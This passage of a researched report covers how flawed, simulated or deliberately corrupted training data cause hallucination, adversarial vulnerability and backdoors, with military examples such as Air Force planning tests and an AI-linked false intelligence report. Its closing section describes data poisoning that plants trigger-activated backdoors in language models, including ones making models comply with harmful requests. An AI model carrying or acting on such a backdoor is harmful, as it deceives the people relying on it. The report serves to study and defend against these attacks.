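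In 2022, Lin and colleagues called such errors imitative falsehoods. They wrote 817 questions on subjects that many people are mistaken about, such as health and superstitions. The best model they tested answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse, presumably because they had learned the popular misconceptions more thoroughly. These models are old, and Kalai and colleagues note that post-training has since reduced such errors, such as repeating conspiracy theories.

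Errors in training data affect rare facts much more than common ones. One wrong document among a million on the same subject has little influence, but if the only report on a new missile launcher gives the wrong range, the training data contains no correct figure to offset it. The model may then repeat the error or invent a different figure. Corrections after training help mainly with misconceptions common enough for somebody to notice. Outdated statements cause similar errors, because a model has no reliable way to detect that something true in its training data has since become false.

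Asking a model the same question several times can help distinguish answers it made up from falsehoods it learned from its data. When asked repeatedly for a person's birthday, DeepSeek-V3 gave a different date each time, which is typical of a guess. Researchers have used such inconsistencies to detect hallucination. But a model tends to repeat a falsehood it has learned, so this check misses errors that look reliable because they are consistent. An adversary can exploit this by planting false statements in the training data.

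### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Developers often fine-tune a general model on a specialist subject, which can cause hallucination even if the new material is correct. In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on short factual questions. They first tested which questions the model could already answer, then varied the share of training questions that it could not.

The model learned the new facts more slowly than it learned to give answers it already knew. As it learned them, it got more questions wrong that it could have answered before. Stopping training early avoided most of the damage. Kalai and colleagues summarise the pattern as hallucination falling at first and then rising. Image classifiers similarly learn correct labels before they memorise random ones, although in this case the model's new facts were true.

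One explanation is that each unfamiliar example trains the model to answer confidently when it hasn't learned the answer, and the model then does the same with other questions. Familiar examples instead train it to use what it learned earlier. PaLM 2 is several generations old and the experiment used only short questions and answers, so the effect could be smaller for current models or longer training texts.

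The finding matters for armed forces because language models may lack training on military jargon and acronyms, as Col. John Ohlund, who directs a US Air Force programme on battle management, has warned. Gekhman's results suggest that giving a model the relevant pages of a manual with each question would be safer than fine-tuning it on a manual full of unfamiliar facts. This approach would also make the manual easier to update.

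### Tumours that appear and disappear

Image models can also hallucinate. In 2018, Cohen, Luck and Honari studied models that turn one type of brain scan into another, which hospitals could use to avoid a second scan. They varied the share of training images with tumours. The model removed tumours from patients' scans when all the target images showed healthy brains, and added tumours to healthy brains when all the target images showed tumours.

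This happens because the translator, like the adapted models described earlier, learns to fool a discriminator. To succeed completely, its scans as a group have to look like real scans of the target type. If a share p of the original scans and a share q of the target scans show tumours, the translator has to add or remove tumours in at least

|p − q|

of the scans. If half the patients have tumours and none of the target scans do, for example, a perfect match requires the model to remove every tumour. The model Cohen and colleagues studied most closely, CycleGAN, also requires that a second network can recover the original scan from the translation. This offers less protection than it seems to, because the translation can keep faint traces of a tumour that a doctor wouldn't see.

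A model will invent features if its training data contains the wrong mix of scans, even when every scan is real and every diagnosis is correct. Cohen and colleagues deliberately used extreme mixes, so ordinary datasets should cause fewer errors. A rare condition may still disappear from a translated scan if it is rarer in the target scans than among the patients. The same mechanism could remove an unusual vehicle from a simulated image when a model alters the image to look like a measured one.

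### The Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force has compared AI planning tools with officers in its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments. In DASH-2, in the summer of 2025, six companies and a military team had two weeks to build tools that match weapons to targets. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Maj. Gen. Robert Claude said the tools produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in about 16 minutes. The tools were about 400 times faster per plan, but some of their plans wouldn't have worked.

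In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the general's example of the subtle errors was a plan to use an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. He said the developers hadn't had time to build in all the relevant factors, and didn't mention training data. This sounds more like a missing rule than an invented fact, despite the word "hallucinations" in the headline.

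The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) is more favourable, describing the tools' accuracy as "on par with human performance". In one case, it reports, a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Both accounts could be true, since human plans can be unworkable too.

Speed makes these errors harder to manage. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 70% of 6,000 solutions were valid, 1,800 would be unworkable. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need almost 17 hours to check them all. Commanders would look at only a few, so how the tool ranks its own solutions might matter more than its average accuracy.

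DASH-3 followed in September 2025 with participants from the United States, Canada and Britain. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best tool's plans were 97% "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% for human plans. The human plans took about 19 minutes, while the tools took less than a minute. Ohlund said his team had observed no hallucinations.

These figures compare the best of several tools with human participants in general, and the Air Force didn't publish the other tools' results. The human participants were also at a disadvantage, as Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. Most had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved things such as electronic warfare and a drifting navy ship. They had an hour to solve the problems and were deliberately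 put under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training.

The data suited the software unusually well. Real performance figures for weapons and networks are classified, so the organisers used unclassified stand-ins. People and tools received the same 20 or so pages of instructions and tables, including each weapon's chance of defeating a given target. The company behind the best tool had put all the data into a consistent format and translated the written instructions for its software. Breaking Defense points out that basing a model's output on a defined dataset that people have checked is a well-established way to reduce hallucination.

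The result is therefore good evidence that a tool can plan well from complete, clean documents, but it doesn't show how well the tool would plan from the contradictory and outdated records of a real war. It also doesn't show whether developers had fixed the fault the general described in DASH-2, because the simulation didn't fully include weather. Human operators added its effects by hand, as events such as airfield closures. One participant, Lt. Ashley Nguyen, called some of the output "about 80% solutions", a good basis for further work.

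Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Henley's later account of the series, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, describes a further two-week experiment but gives no error rates. The 97% figure is therefore based on initial results from one tool in one experiment.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed in September that the report was false. This CNN article relies on four anonymous sources. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) quotes one of them as saying the report "almost started a war".

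An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, then circulated it. Aircraft were airborne and armed teams were preparing to board when officials examined the report more closely and called off the operation.

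No source traces the error to training data, and the accounts disagree on what kind of error it was. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says the chatbot made up its conclusion, while The Straits Times says it misidentified the material. An invented cargo and a misread chemical name would have different causes. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying, and it is unclear whether the analyst used a commercial or a government chatbot. The Maritime Executive adds that recent leading models are less likely to invent things than older, cheaper ones, but it gives no figures, and nobody has said which kind the analyst used.

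The error may have come from a gap in the chatbot's knowledge, a misreading of a correct document, or reliance on a wrong record. Better training data would help mainly with the first. The people who relied on the system also made mistakes, since the analyst didn't notice the error and commanders began preparations based on the report.

It is also unclear whether anyone checked the report before it reached them. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* notes that military organisations use different AI systems and check their output in different ways. CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before, and that the services have no common standards for catching AI mistakes when identifying and selecting targets.

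Three Democratic senators have asked inspectors general to investigate the ship and the Minab strike, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. In their letter, which relies on public reports, they describe the ship case only as a "potential" hallucination. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's requests for comment, so an investigation may be the only way to find out what information the chatbot was given and what it added.

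Even rare errors matter when a system has many users. In September 2025, The War Zone reported a Pentagon official's estimate that fewer than 50,000 of the department's three million people used AI in their work. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million have since used the department's GenAI.mil service, entering tens of millions of prompts within five months. If only one answer in 10,000 contained a serious false claim, 20 million prompts would produce 2,000 such claims. Most would do no harm, but the dangerous ones would look the same as the rest in the standard format. If each claim had been linked to its source record, officials could at least have checked the ship's manifest before they sent the aircraft.

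## How imperfect data make models easier to fool

An opponent can also deliberately cause the kinds of wrong answers described so far by changing an input so slightly that a person would hardly notice. For example, a car's vision system may misclassify a slightly altered stop sign as a speed limit sign. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn et al., 2023) reviews 77 papers on how training data affect models' vulnerability to these inputs. Most of those papers tested only images or used very simple mathematical models of data, so their findings may not apply to other sensors.

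### Ordinary error and adversarial risk

A model's ordinary error is the share of new inputs it gets wrong. Its adversarial risk is the share of new inputs for which some small change would make it wrong. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, define the two for a model f, an input x and its correct label y:

ordinary error = P[f(x) ≠ y]

adversarial risk = P[f(z) ≠ y for some z within distance ρ of x]

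Here ρ is the largest change allowed. An unchanged input is also within this limit, so adversarial risk is never lower than ordinary error. Researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still gets right after software has searched for a harmful change. A better search might find more such changes, so the true robust accuracy may be lower than reported.

The two kinds of error can differ greatly. In *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?*, Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues (2024) tested a ResNet-50 trained on real photographs from ImageNet. The model got 80% of new photographs right, but only 17% when software could change every brightness value by up to 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image.

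A simple model shows why such small changes can be enough. Suppose it multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results to get a score. If an attacker changes every pixel by 0.01, choosing each direction so that the effects add up, the score moves by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically move the score by only 0.01. A model that handles sensor noise well can therefore still be easy to fool.

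Most of these tests assume that the attacker can change every pixel slightly. Someone who paints a stripe on a lorry changes a few pixels a lot and can't control the rest. The percentages below therefore measure how sensitive a model is to small changes, not how likely an opponent is to succeed in the field.

### Memorised wrong labels

Networks can memorise randomly wrong labels with little loss of ordinary accuracy, but the memorised errors can still give an attacker something to exploit. Suppose 1% of the training labels are wrong at random, and 100 training images are so similar to a new image that a small change would turn it into any one of them. The chance that at least one of the 100 has a wrong label is

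1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A model that fits every training label gives the wrong answer for any mislabelled training image. An attacker can fool it by altering a new image until it matches the mislabelled one. Test accuracy hardly changes, because the region of wrong answers around a mislabelled image can be tiny, and new images seldom fall inside it by chance. The table gives the probability of this for other cases.

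| Share of wrong labels | 10 similar images | 100 similar images | 1,000 similar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

More data make a model easier to fool if the share of wrong labels stays the same and the model still fits every label. But they improve its ordinary accuracy, because random errors average out.

Sanyal and colleagues turned this intuition into a theorem. In its simplest case, the images fall into K equally common clusters. Each cluster has one correct label and is small enough that an attacker can change any image in it into any other. If a share η of the labels is wrong and the training set contains at least

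m = (K/η) · ln(K/δ)

images, then with probability 1 − δ every cluster contains a wrong label. The adversarial risk of any model that fits all the labels is then 100%. With 100 clusters, 1% wrong labels and δ = 5%, this takes about 76,000 images, of which about 760 have wrong labels.

They tested the idea on artificial images, made by adding random noise to one picture of a handwritten 0 and one of a 1. They flipped some labels and tried to train a network to fit every label. With little noise, the network couldn't tell the mislabelled images from the rest, so it couldn't memorise them, and adversarial error stayed low. With more noise it memorised them, and over a range of label error rates, adversarial error jumped while ordinary error stayed close to zero.

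The adversarial examples mostly lay close to mislabelled training images, as the theorem predicts. They were much less common early in training, before the network had memorised the wrong labels. Stopping training early can therefore reduce this risk too, although the network may then fail to learn rare but correctly labelled examples.

Real images may not form such neat clusters. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, proved a version for almost any collection of images. Let N be the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover all possible images. With at least

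m = (8N/η) · ln(2N/δ)

training images, any model that fits every label has an adversarial risk of at least 25%, again with probability 1 − δ. For N = 100 and the same error rate as before, that is about 660,000 images.

For real images, however, N is extremely large. Paleka and Sanyal themselves roughly estimate that the theorem would require at least 10⁷⁸⁴ handwritten digits to explain an effect that experiments show with 50,000. The 63% example has the same weakness, because a new image may have no training image within the distance these tests allow. Even two photographs of one tank from the same spot will usually differ by more than that.

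They also proved that the theorem can't be improved much without further assumptions, because for some kinds of data a model can fit a vast number of wrong labels and remain robust. They suggest that neural networks are easier to fool than these ideal models because a network's answers tend to change smoothly. One memorised wrong label can therefore make a large area vulnerable, whereas an ideal model confines the error to a tiny region. A constructed example and some experiments support this explanation, but it remains a conjecture for real networks. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorems that wrong labels make networks easier to fool in practice.

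### Why human mistakes do less harm

Paleka and Sanyal also compared random labelling errors with real ones. They used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which each picture's label was the majority choice of three people. About 9% of the labels were wrong in CIFAR-10 and about 40% in CIFAR-100. They trained networks to fit all of these labels, then trained others on labels with the same share of random errors.

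In both collections, random labelling errors made networks easier to fool than human errors did. On CIFAR-10, the network that had memorised the human errors was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels. This is probably because people tend to mislabel unusual pictures. An unusual picture has few others near it, so memorising its wrong label makes few others vulnerable to attack.

Scattered label errors make a model easier to fool than clustered ones do, although clustered errors do more harm to ordinary accuracy. In the earlier example, all 27 wrong labels were on tanks under camouflage nets, so none were near the ordinary tanks. If the errors had been scattered across all the tanks, an attacker would have had more ways to fool the model about ordinary ones. A developer who knows only the share of wrong labels can't tell which problem to expect.

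### Training on altered images

The main defence is adversarial training, which already appeared in the MOCEM radar experiments. It minimises the loss on the worst altered version of each training image:

minimise over θ: Σᵢ max L(x′, yᵢ; θ), where x′ is any image within distance ρ of xᵢ

Adversarial training makes it harder for a model to memorise a wrong label, because the model would have to give the wrong answer throughout the area around that image. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of the MNIST digits. An ordinary network fitted every label. An adversarially trained network's predictions differed from 997 training labels, and 994 of these were among the randomised ones.

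The defence was only partial, though, because the network must still have memorised about seven-eighths of the wrongly labelled images. With MNIST's usual 60,000 training images, 15% is 9,000, and about 8,100 of those would have a wrong label after excluding those labelled correctly by chance.

Adversarial training also tends to stop a model from learning rare examples with correct labels, because a picture of an unusual cat is hard to distinguish from a dog mislabelled as a cat. Sanyal and colleagues found that a ResNet-50's accuracy on unaltered images fell from 95% without adversarial training to 93% when it was trained against small changes and 82% when it was trained against larger ones. They attribute part of this loss to rare training examples that the network had not memorised. If a developer has only a dozen images of a launcher, a model trained this way could therefore fail to learn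 from some of them.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cites work in which memorising unusual but correct examples improved ordinary accuracy but did little for robustness. Skipping such examples may therefore make sense if robustness is all that matters, but a model that withstands attacks when identifying common lorries is of little use if it never recognises the launcher.

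### How many examples robust learning needs

Even with perfect labels, a dataset large enough for an accurate model may be far too small for a robust one. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for a simple kind of data. An "image" consists of d numbers. Each class has an average image θ or −θ, and every image adds random noise to its class average:

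x = y · θ + noise, with y = +1 or −1

The simplest way to learn θ is to average the training images, after reversing the sign of those from the negative class. The classifier multiplies each number in a new image by the matching number in this average, adds up the results, and predicts the positive class if the total is positive and the negative class otherwise.

Suppose each example has 10,000 numbers, the corresponding entries of θ are each +1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. An attacker may change each number in the example by up to 0.5, a tenth of that standard deviation.

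| Training images | Error on unaltered images | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | almost none | 71% |
| 10 | almost none | 0.5% |
| 25 | almost none | almost none |

After training on one image, the classifier's weights are mostly noise. It is still accurate because the weak signals in each image's 10,000 numbers add up while the noise mostly cancels. But an attacker can change every number in the direction that its weight makes harmful, and so can exploit even the many weights that are large only by chance. More training images average out this noise and leave less to exploit.

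Schmidt and colleagues proved that this isn't just a fault of averaging. They let the noise grow with the size of the image, in proportion to d^(1/4), so that one training image still gives at least 99% ordinary accuracy. Robustness to changes of size ε then requires a number of images roughly proportional to

ε² · √d

apart from a logarithmic factor, whatever the algorithm. An image with 100 times as many numbers would need about ten times as many examples.

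In the proof, an attacker has the same training images as the developer and uses them to make the best possible guess at θ. The attacker subtracts this guess from new images of the positive class and adds it to new images of the negative class. The altered images look the same for both classes, so no classifier can do better than chance. The attack works as long as every number in the guess is smaller than the allowed change. With few training images, these numbers are small, so the attack succeeds.

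How much extra data a model needs to be robust depends heavily on the kind of data. If every pixel is either black or white, a model can completely undo small changes by rounding each pixel to the nearer of the two. In Schmidt and colleagues' model of such data, one example is enough for robustness as well as accuracy. This probably helps explain why networks were already about 90% robust on MNIST digits, which are nearly black and white. Photographs and radar images contain many shades of grey, so rounding would destroy information that the model needs.

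Experiments on photographs fit the theory better. After adversarial training, Schmidt and colleagues' network resisted attack on almost all of the CIFAR-10 images it had trained on. On new images, its accuracy was 47% under attack (robust accuracy) and about 87% without attack (ordinary accuracy). Evidently, the network could learn to resist attack but had too few examples to generalise that resistance to new images. On a dataset of more than 600,000 house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did as training images were added.

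Part of this gap may come from adversarial training itself. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, point out that an altered image keeps its original label even when the change makes the image more ambiguous. If the changes shift 10% of the true probability to other classes, the effect is similar to having 10% wrong labels. This could explain why robust accuracy on new images often starts to fall when adversarial training runs for a long time. In their test, networks overfitted a fixed set of adversarially altered images but not images with random noise added. Softer labels, which give some probability to other classes, reduced the problem.

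More data help only if the model doesn't memorise the errors in them. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) compares methods that predict a number instead of a class. In one simulation, when the training set grew from 80 to 300 examples, the prediction error under attack rose from 1.23 to 2.25 for a method that fitted every point and fell from 0.19 to 0.12 for one that didn't. Buying more labels of the same quality could therefore make a model easier to fool.

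### Clues that are easy to disturb

Even if every training label is correct, a model can also be vulnerable because it relies on clues that an attacker can change. Suppose a faint pattern of pixels identifies the vehicle in 99% of training images and the vehicle's shape does so in 95%. Ordinary training favours the pattern because it lowers the loss more. An attacker who can change each pixel slightly can erase the pattern or replace it with another vehicle's, but can't change the shape.

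The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) attributes adversarial vulnerability to fragile features rather than memorisation. It bases this conclusion on earlier work about those features and notes a lack of relevant studies on memorisation and attacks. However, it overlooks experiments by Sanyal and colleagues in which adding wrong labels clearly increased adversarial error. They also found that removing wrong labels doesn't make a network robust, so both causes seem to be real.

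Sanyal and colleagues found that ordinary networks draw simpler boundaries between classes than robustness requires, and that more detailed labels help. They trained one network on the 100 narrow categories of CIFAR-100, merged its answers into broader categories, and compared it with a network trained only on the broad ones. The first network was harder to fool at every size of change to the images they tested. For a military dataset, this suggests recording each tank's type even if users only need to know that it is a tank. The extra detail takes more expert time and leaves fewer examples per label.

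Simulators can add fragile clues of their own. If the 3D model of a T-72 has a plate at slightly the wrong angle, every simulated T-72 will contain the same false echo, and a model can learn it as a reliable sign of the tank. In the radar experiments with the MOCEM simulator, adversarial training raised accuracy on measured images by 16 points, presumably because it made the models rely less on fine details that the simulator got wrong. This is only indirect evidence that simulator errors make models easier to fool, because the researchers measured accuracy on unaltered images and didn't attack the models.

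Image generators also leave traces in their output. Singh and colleagues mention fine repeating patterns from older generators and fainter ones from diffusion models. They tested whether classifiers trained on generated images rely more on texture, using pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Compared with classifiers trained on real photographs, these classifiers tended to rely more on shape and depended on backgrounds about as much. These results don't support the idea that generator traces are the main cause of vulnerability, although the shape test doesn't rule out other fragile clues.

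### Models trained only on generated images

Singh and colleagues nevertheless found that classifiers trained on generated images were easier to fool than classifiers of the same design trained on real images. They again allowed changes of up to 1/255. ViT-B is a widely used transformer network, and CLIP learns from images paired with captions.

| Model | Training images | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy under attack | Share of accuracy kept |
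|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | real | 80.1% | 16.7% | 21% |
| ResNet-50 | generated | 42.9% | 1.3% | 3% |
| ViT-B | real | 76.8% | 20.5% | 27% |
| ViT-B | generated | 51.0% | 5.1% | 10% |
| CLIP | real | 68.3% | 6.3% | 9% |
| CLIP | generated | 55.1% | 2.0% | 4% |

The models trained on generated images started from a much lower accuracy, so the last column is the fairer comparison. Even that column may not isolate the effect of the images, because different teams trained the models with different methods. The method clearly matters. Among models that first learned from unlabelled images, one trained on 600 million generated images kept 8% of its accuracy, while three trained on real images kept 2%, 12% and 22%. None of the models had a defence against attack, and all did badly.

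Models trained on generated images also coped less well with ordinary blur, noise and snow. On average, the ResNet-50 trained on real photographs kept 66% of its accuracy on images with these flaws, while the one trained on generated images kept 34%. Singh and colleagues suggest that this is because real photographs already contain such flaws, whereas generated images tend to be clean. Developers could presumably recover some of the lost accuracy by adding blur and noise to generated images, as the radar researchers did.

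Singh and colleagues found that training on generated images made CLIP models easier to fool than training on real ones, but mixing in real images removed this disadvantage. They compared models that had each trained on 371 million images. Against a simpler attack, the model trained on generated images kept 4% of its accuracy, while the models trained on real images and on a mixture both kept 12%. Increasing the number of generated images from 64 million to 371 million didn't help, but the same increase in real images raised the share of accuracy kept from 9% to 12%.

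### Generated images in adversarial training

Generated images make models harder to fool when developers add them to real ones and use adversarial training. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) describes this as arguably the most effective approach so far to the overfitting that limits adversarial training. It compares results on CIFAR-10 when pixel values change by up to 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range.

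| Generated images | Network | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | WRN-34-10 | 84.6% | 55.3% |
| 1 million | WRN-28-10 | 91.1% | 63.4% |
| 20 million | WRN-28-10 | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| 50 million | ViT-B | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| 50 million, with the generator's features | ViT-B | 95.1% | 72.0% |

The networks and training length differ between some rows, so not all of the 17-point gain comes from the images. Training length alone seems to explain little of the gain, since doubling it with one million generated images added 0.6 points.

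The ImageNet results allow a cleaner comparison, because each network was trained both with and without four million generated images. With the generated images, robust accuracy against changes of up to 4/255 per pixel rose from 49.4% to 54.3% for ConvNeXt-B and from 51.6% to 54.9% for ViT-B. When Huang and colleagues limited the total change to the image instead of the change to each pixel, ConvNeXt-B's robust accuracy still rose, but ViT-B's fell from 53.3% to 50.8%.

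Huang and colleagues' own addition, shown in the last row of the CIFAR-10 table, was to train the classifier to imitate a diffusion model's internal features as well as to give the right label. A diffusion model develops these features while learning to remove noise, and small changes to an image disturb them less than they disturb an ordinary classifier's features. Even without generated images, this training raised robust accuracy from 55.3% to 57.7% and ordinary accuracy from 84.6% to 89.2%.

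These gains need explaining because the CIFAR-10 generator was trained only on the same real photographs as the classifier. Schmidt and colleagues' lower limit applies to any algorithm, including one that first trains a generator. In their simple model, a generator fitted to one image would produce endless noisy copies of it, and averaging these would return the original image. Generated images can still help with photographs, apparently because ordinary networks make poor use of the real images they have. Earlier researchers attributed the improvement to the realism of the generated images. Huang and colleagues doubt that realism is the most important factor and note that generated images tend to be easier to classify than real ones.

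Robustness remains far below ordinary accuracy. The best network in one comparison misclassifies about 5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, which are only 32 pixels wide, and 28% of altered ones. Other defences use a diffusion model to clean each image before classifying it, but they are slow, and attacks designed for them have succeeded. Methods that come with a mathematical guarantee often need more computation or do worse in tests.

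The CIFAR-10 generator was also trained on 5,000 labelled photographs of each class. A generator trained on only a dozen images of a missile launcher would have to invent most of the launcher's appearance. Adversarial training on the generated images could then make the classifier very robust at recognising an incorrect version of the launcher.

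## Deliberate corruption of training data

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change what a model does. If enough examples with wrong answers are planted, the model learns those answers just as it would learn right ones. An opponent who can reach the training data therefore doesn't have to alter the images the model receives later.

Some attackers want to lower a model's overall accuracy, for instance by labelling many pictures of tanks as lorries. Others install a backdoor, a response that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The painted stripe mentioned earlier, which makes a model misclassify a tank as a lorry, is a trigger. Unaltered images don't contain the stripe, so they don't contradict the false association, and the model remains accurate on tanks without stripes.

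A backdoor is much harder to find by testing than an attack that lowers a model's overall performance. According to *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a National Academies report for the US Air Force, tests on held-out data should catch an attack that pushes performance below the required level. A model with a backdoor can pass these tests because the test images lack the trigger, and the chapter calls testing every possible trigger "intractable". It adds that a backdoor can work even if every planted label is correct, so checking the labels isn't enough.

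Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* argues that armed forces expose themselves to corrupted data when they mix their own intelligence with commercial and public sources. The risk applies to both a system's training data and the records it consults.

### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many planted documents it takes to install a backdoor in a language model. The researchers, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging in size from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The planted documents were designed to make a model write gibberish after a certain phrase. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100.

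The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect it. Without the phrase, the models wrote normally.

Gibberish is easy to measure but fairly harmless. According to Anthropic's own account of the study, it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues also made models switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests. More training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, but they didn't test whether a backdoor installed in pretraining survives realistic post-training.

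The researchers also put the documents into the training data themselves, which an outsider would find much harder. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text in public comments would reach a training set. They posted nothing on real websites. Instead, they replaced the comments in saved copies of web pages and ran the pages through the filters behind an open dataset called Dolma 3. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of the planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the filters:

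0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

Graf and colleagues point out that this is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. But the 3.4% includes every page with comments, and in their own survey only about 23% of such pages let people post without an account. Counting only those pages would reduce the estimate to about 0.03%, less than half of Wikipedia's share. The planted comments also averaged under 40 words, while Souly's documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so it may take far more than 250 comments to have the same effect.

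### False medical claims that exams miss

An attacker can also plant false statements without any trigger. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary by the US government's healthcare research agency, AHRQ, describes an experiment in which Alber and colleagues planted false medical information in a popular training dataset. NYU Langone, a New York medical centre where some of the researchers work, reports that corrupting as little as 0.001% of the data significantly increased the risk of medical harm.

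Standard tests didn't reveal the corruption. According to TechSpot, the corrupted models did about as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on poisoned examples also scored close to clean models on three medical tests.

If five of the 1,000 questions on an exam concern subjects an attacker has targeted, a model that gets all five wrong loses only half a percentage point, which looks like ordinary variation. A tester would have to ask specifically about those subjects to find the fault.

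Even 0.001% of a training set can be a lot of text. Souly's largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, so 0.001% would be 2.6 million tokens, about six times as many as the 250 documents contained.

### Share or absolute number

For a developer with little data, it matters a great deal whether an attack depends on the number of planted items or on their share of the dataset. The table compares two datasets. The 0.1% in the second row is only an example of a share that an attack might need.

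| | 10,000 items | 10 million items |
|---|---|---|
| Share made up by 250 planted items | 2.5% | 0.0025% |
| Planted items needed if an attack takes a 0.1% share | 10 | 10,000 |
| Planted items needed if an attack takes a fixed 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one of the 250 | about 120 | about 120,000 |

If the success of an attack depends on the share of the training data that is corrupted, scarcity is a serious weakness, because ten bad images could be enough to corrupt a small dataset. If it depends on the number of corrupted items, a small dataset is no easier to corrupt than a large one and is far easier to inspect, provided that the person checking can recognise a planted item.

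For backdoors, the evidence suggests that the number of planted examples matters more than their proportion of the training data. Besides their pretraining experiments, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples mixed with planted ones. The amount of clean data made little difference to the attack's success. This makes sense if the clean examples never contain the trigger.

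Graf and colleagues planted biased opinions instead of triggers. Their text favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, and they measured how often models then preferred the favoured company. They reported results by the planted text's share of the training data. At a share of 0.001%, the preference rose by 3.0 percentage points in a model with 65 million parameters and by 11.1 points in one with 709 million, but the larger model had also trained on 11 times as much planted text because its training set was larger.

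Most of the difference between the two models disappears when they are compared at similar amounts of planted text. With roughly 270,000 planted tokens each, the shifts were 9.5 and 11.1 points, although the shares differed by a factor of ten. With about 2.7 million, the shifts were 18.6 and 17.6 points. Other pairs match less well, and larger models may learn more from each example. Still, the number of planted tokens explains these results better than their share of the training data does.

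The share of planted data probably matters more when correct data contradict it. An attacker who wants to lower accuracy on ordinary tanks has to outweigh the correctly labelled tanks, much as accidental label errors do. A false claim about a common drug similarly competes with many true ones. The relevant figure is then the planted share of the data on that subject, and the size of the whole dataset is a poor guide to it. If a collection of ten million images contains only 12 real pictures of a missile launcher, one planted picture makes up about 8% of the launcher pictures.

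### When all the data come from one source

A developer who uses simulated images has to trust one simulator and its files instead of many outside contributors. In the Salsa radar experiments, 21,600 images of ten vehicles came from ten 3D models. If someone had tampered with one of those models, all 2,160 training images of that vehicle would have been wrong. The labels would not have revealed the tampering, because they come from the user's inputs.

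Ten files are also much easier to protect than 21,600 images. A developer can record a digital fingerprint of each file and check it before every run. This would reveal later changes, but not tampering before the developer downloaded the file. Such earlier tampering is plausible because radar and game-engine researchers have used 3D models from the internet. This inference is based on how the pipeline works, not on evidence of an actual attack.

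Corruption in a generative model's training data reaches the next model only if it passes into the data the first model generates. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, found that ordinary planted content rarely does. They poisoned 2% of the examples used to fine-tune a language model, then had the model answer general questions. They report that under 0.1% of the answers contained the planted content, though their tables include higher figures, one of 1.1% and the rest below 0.5%.

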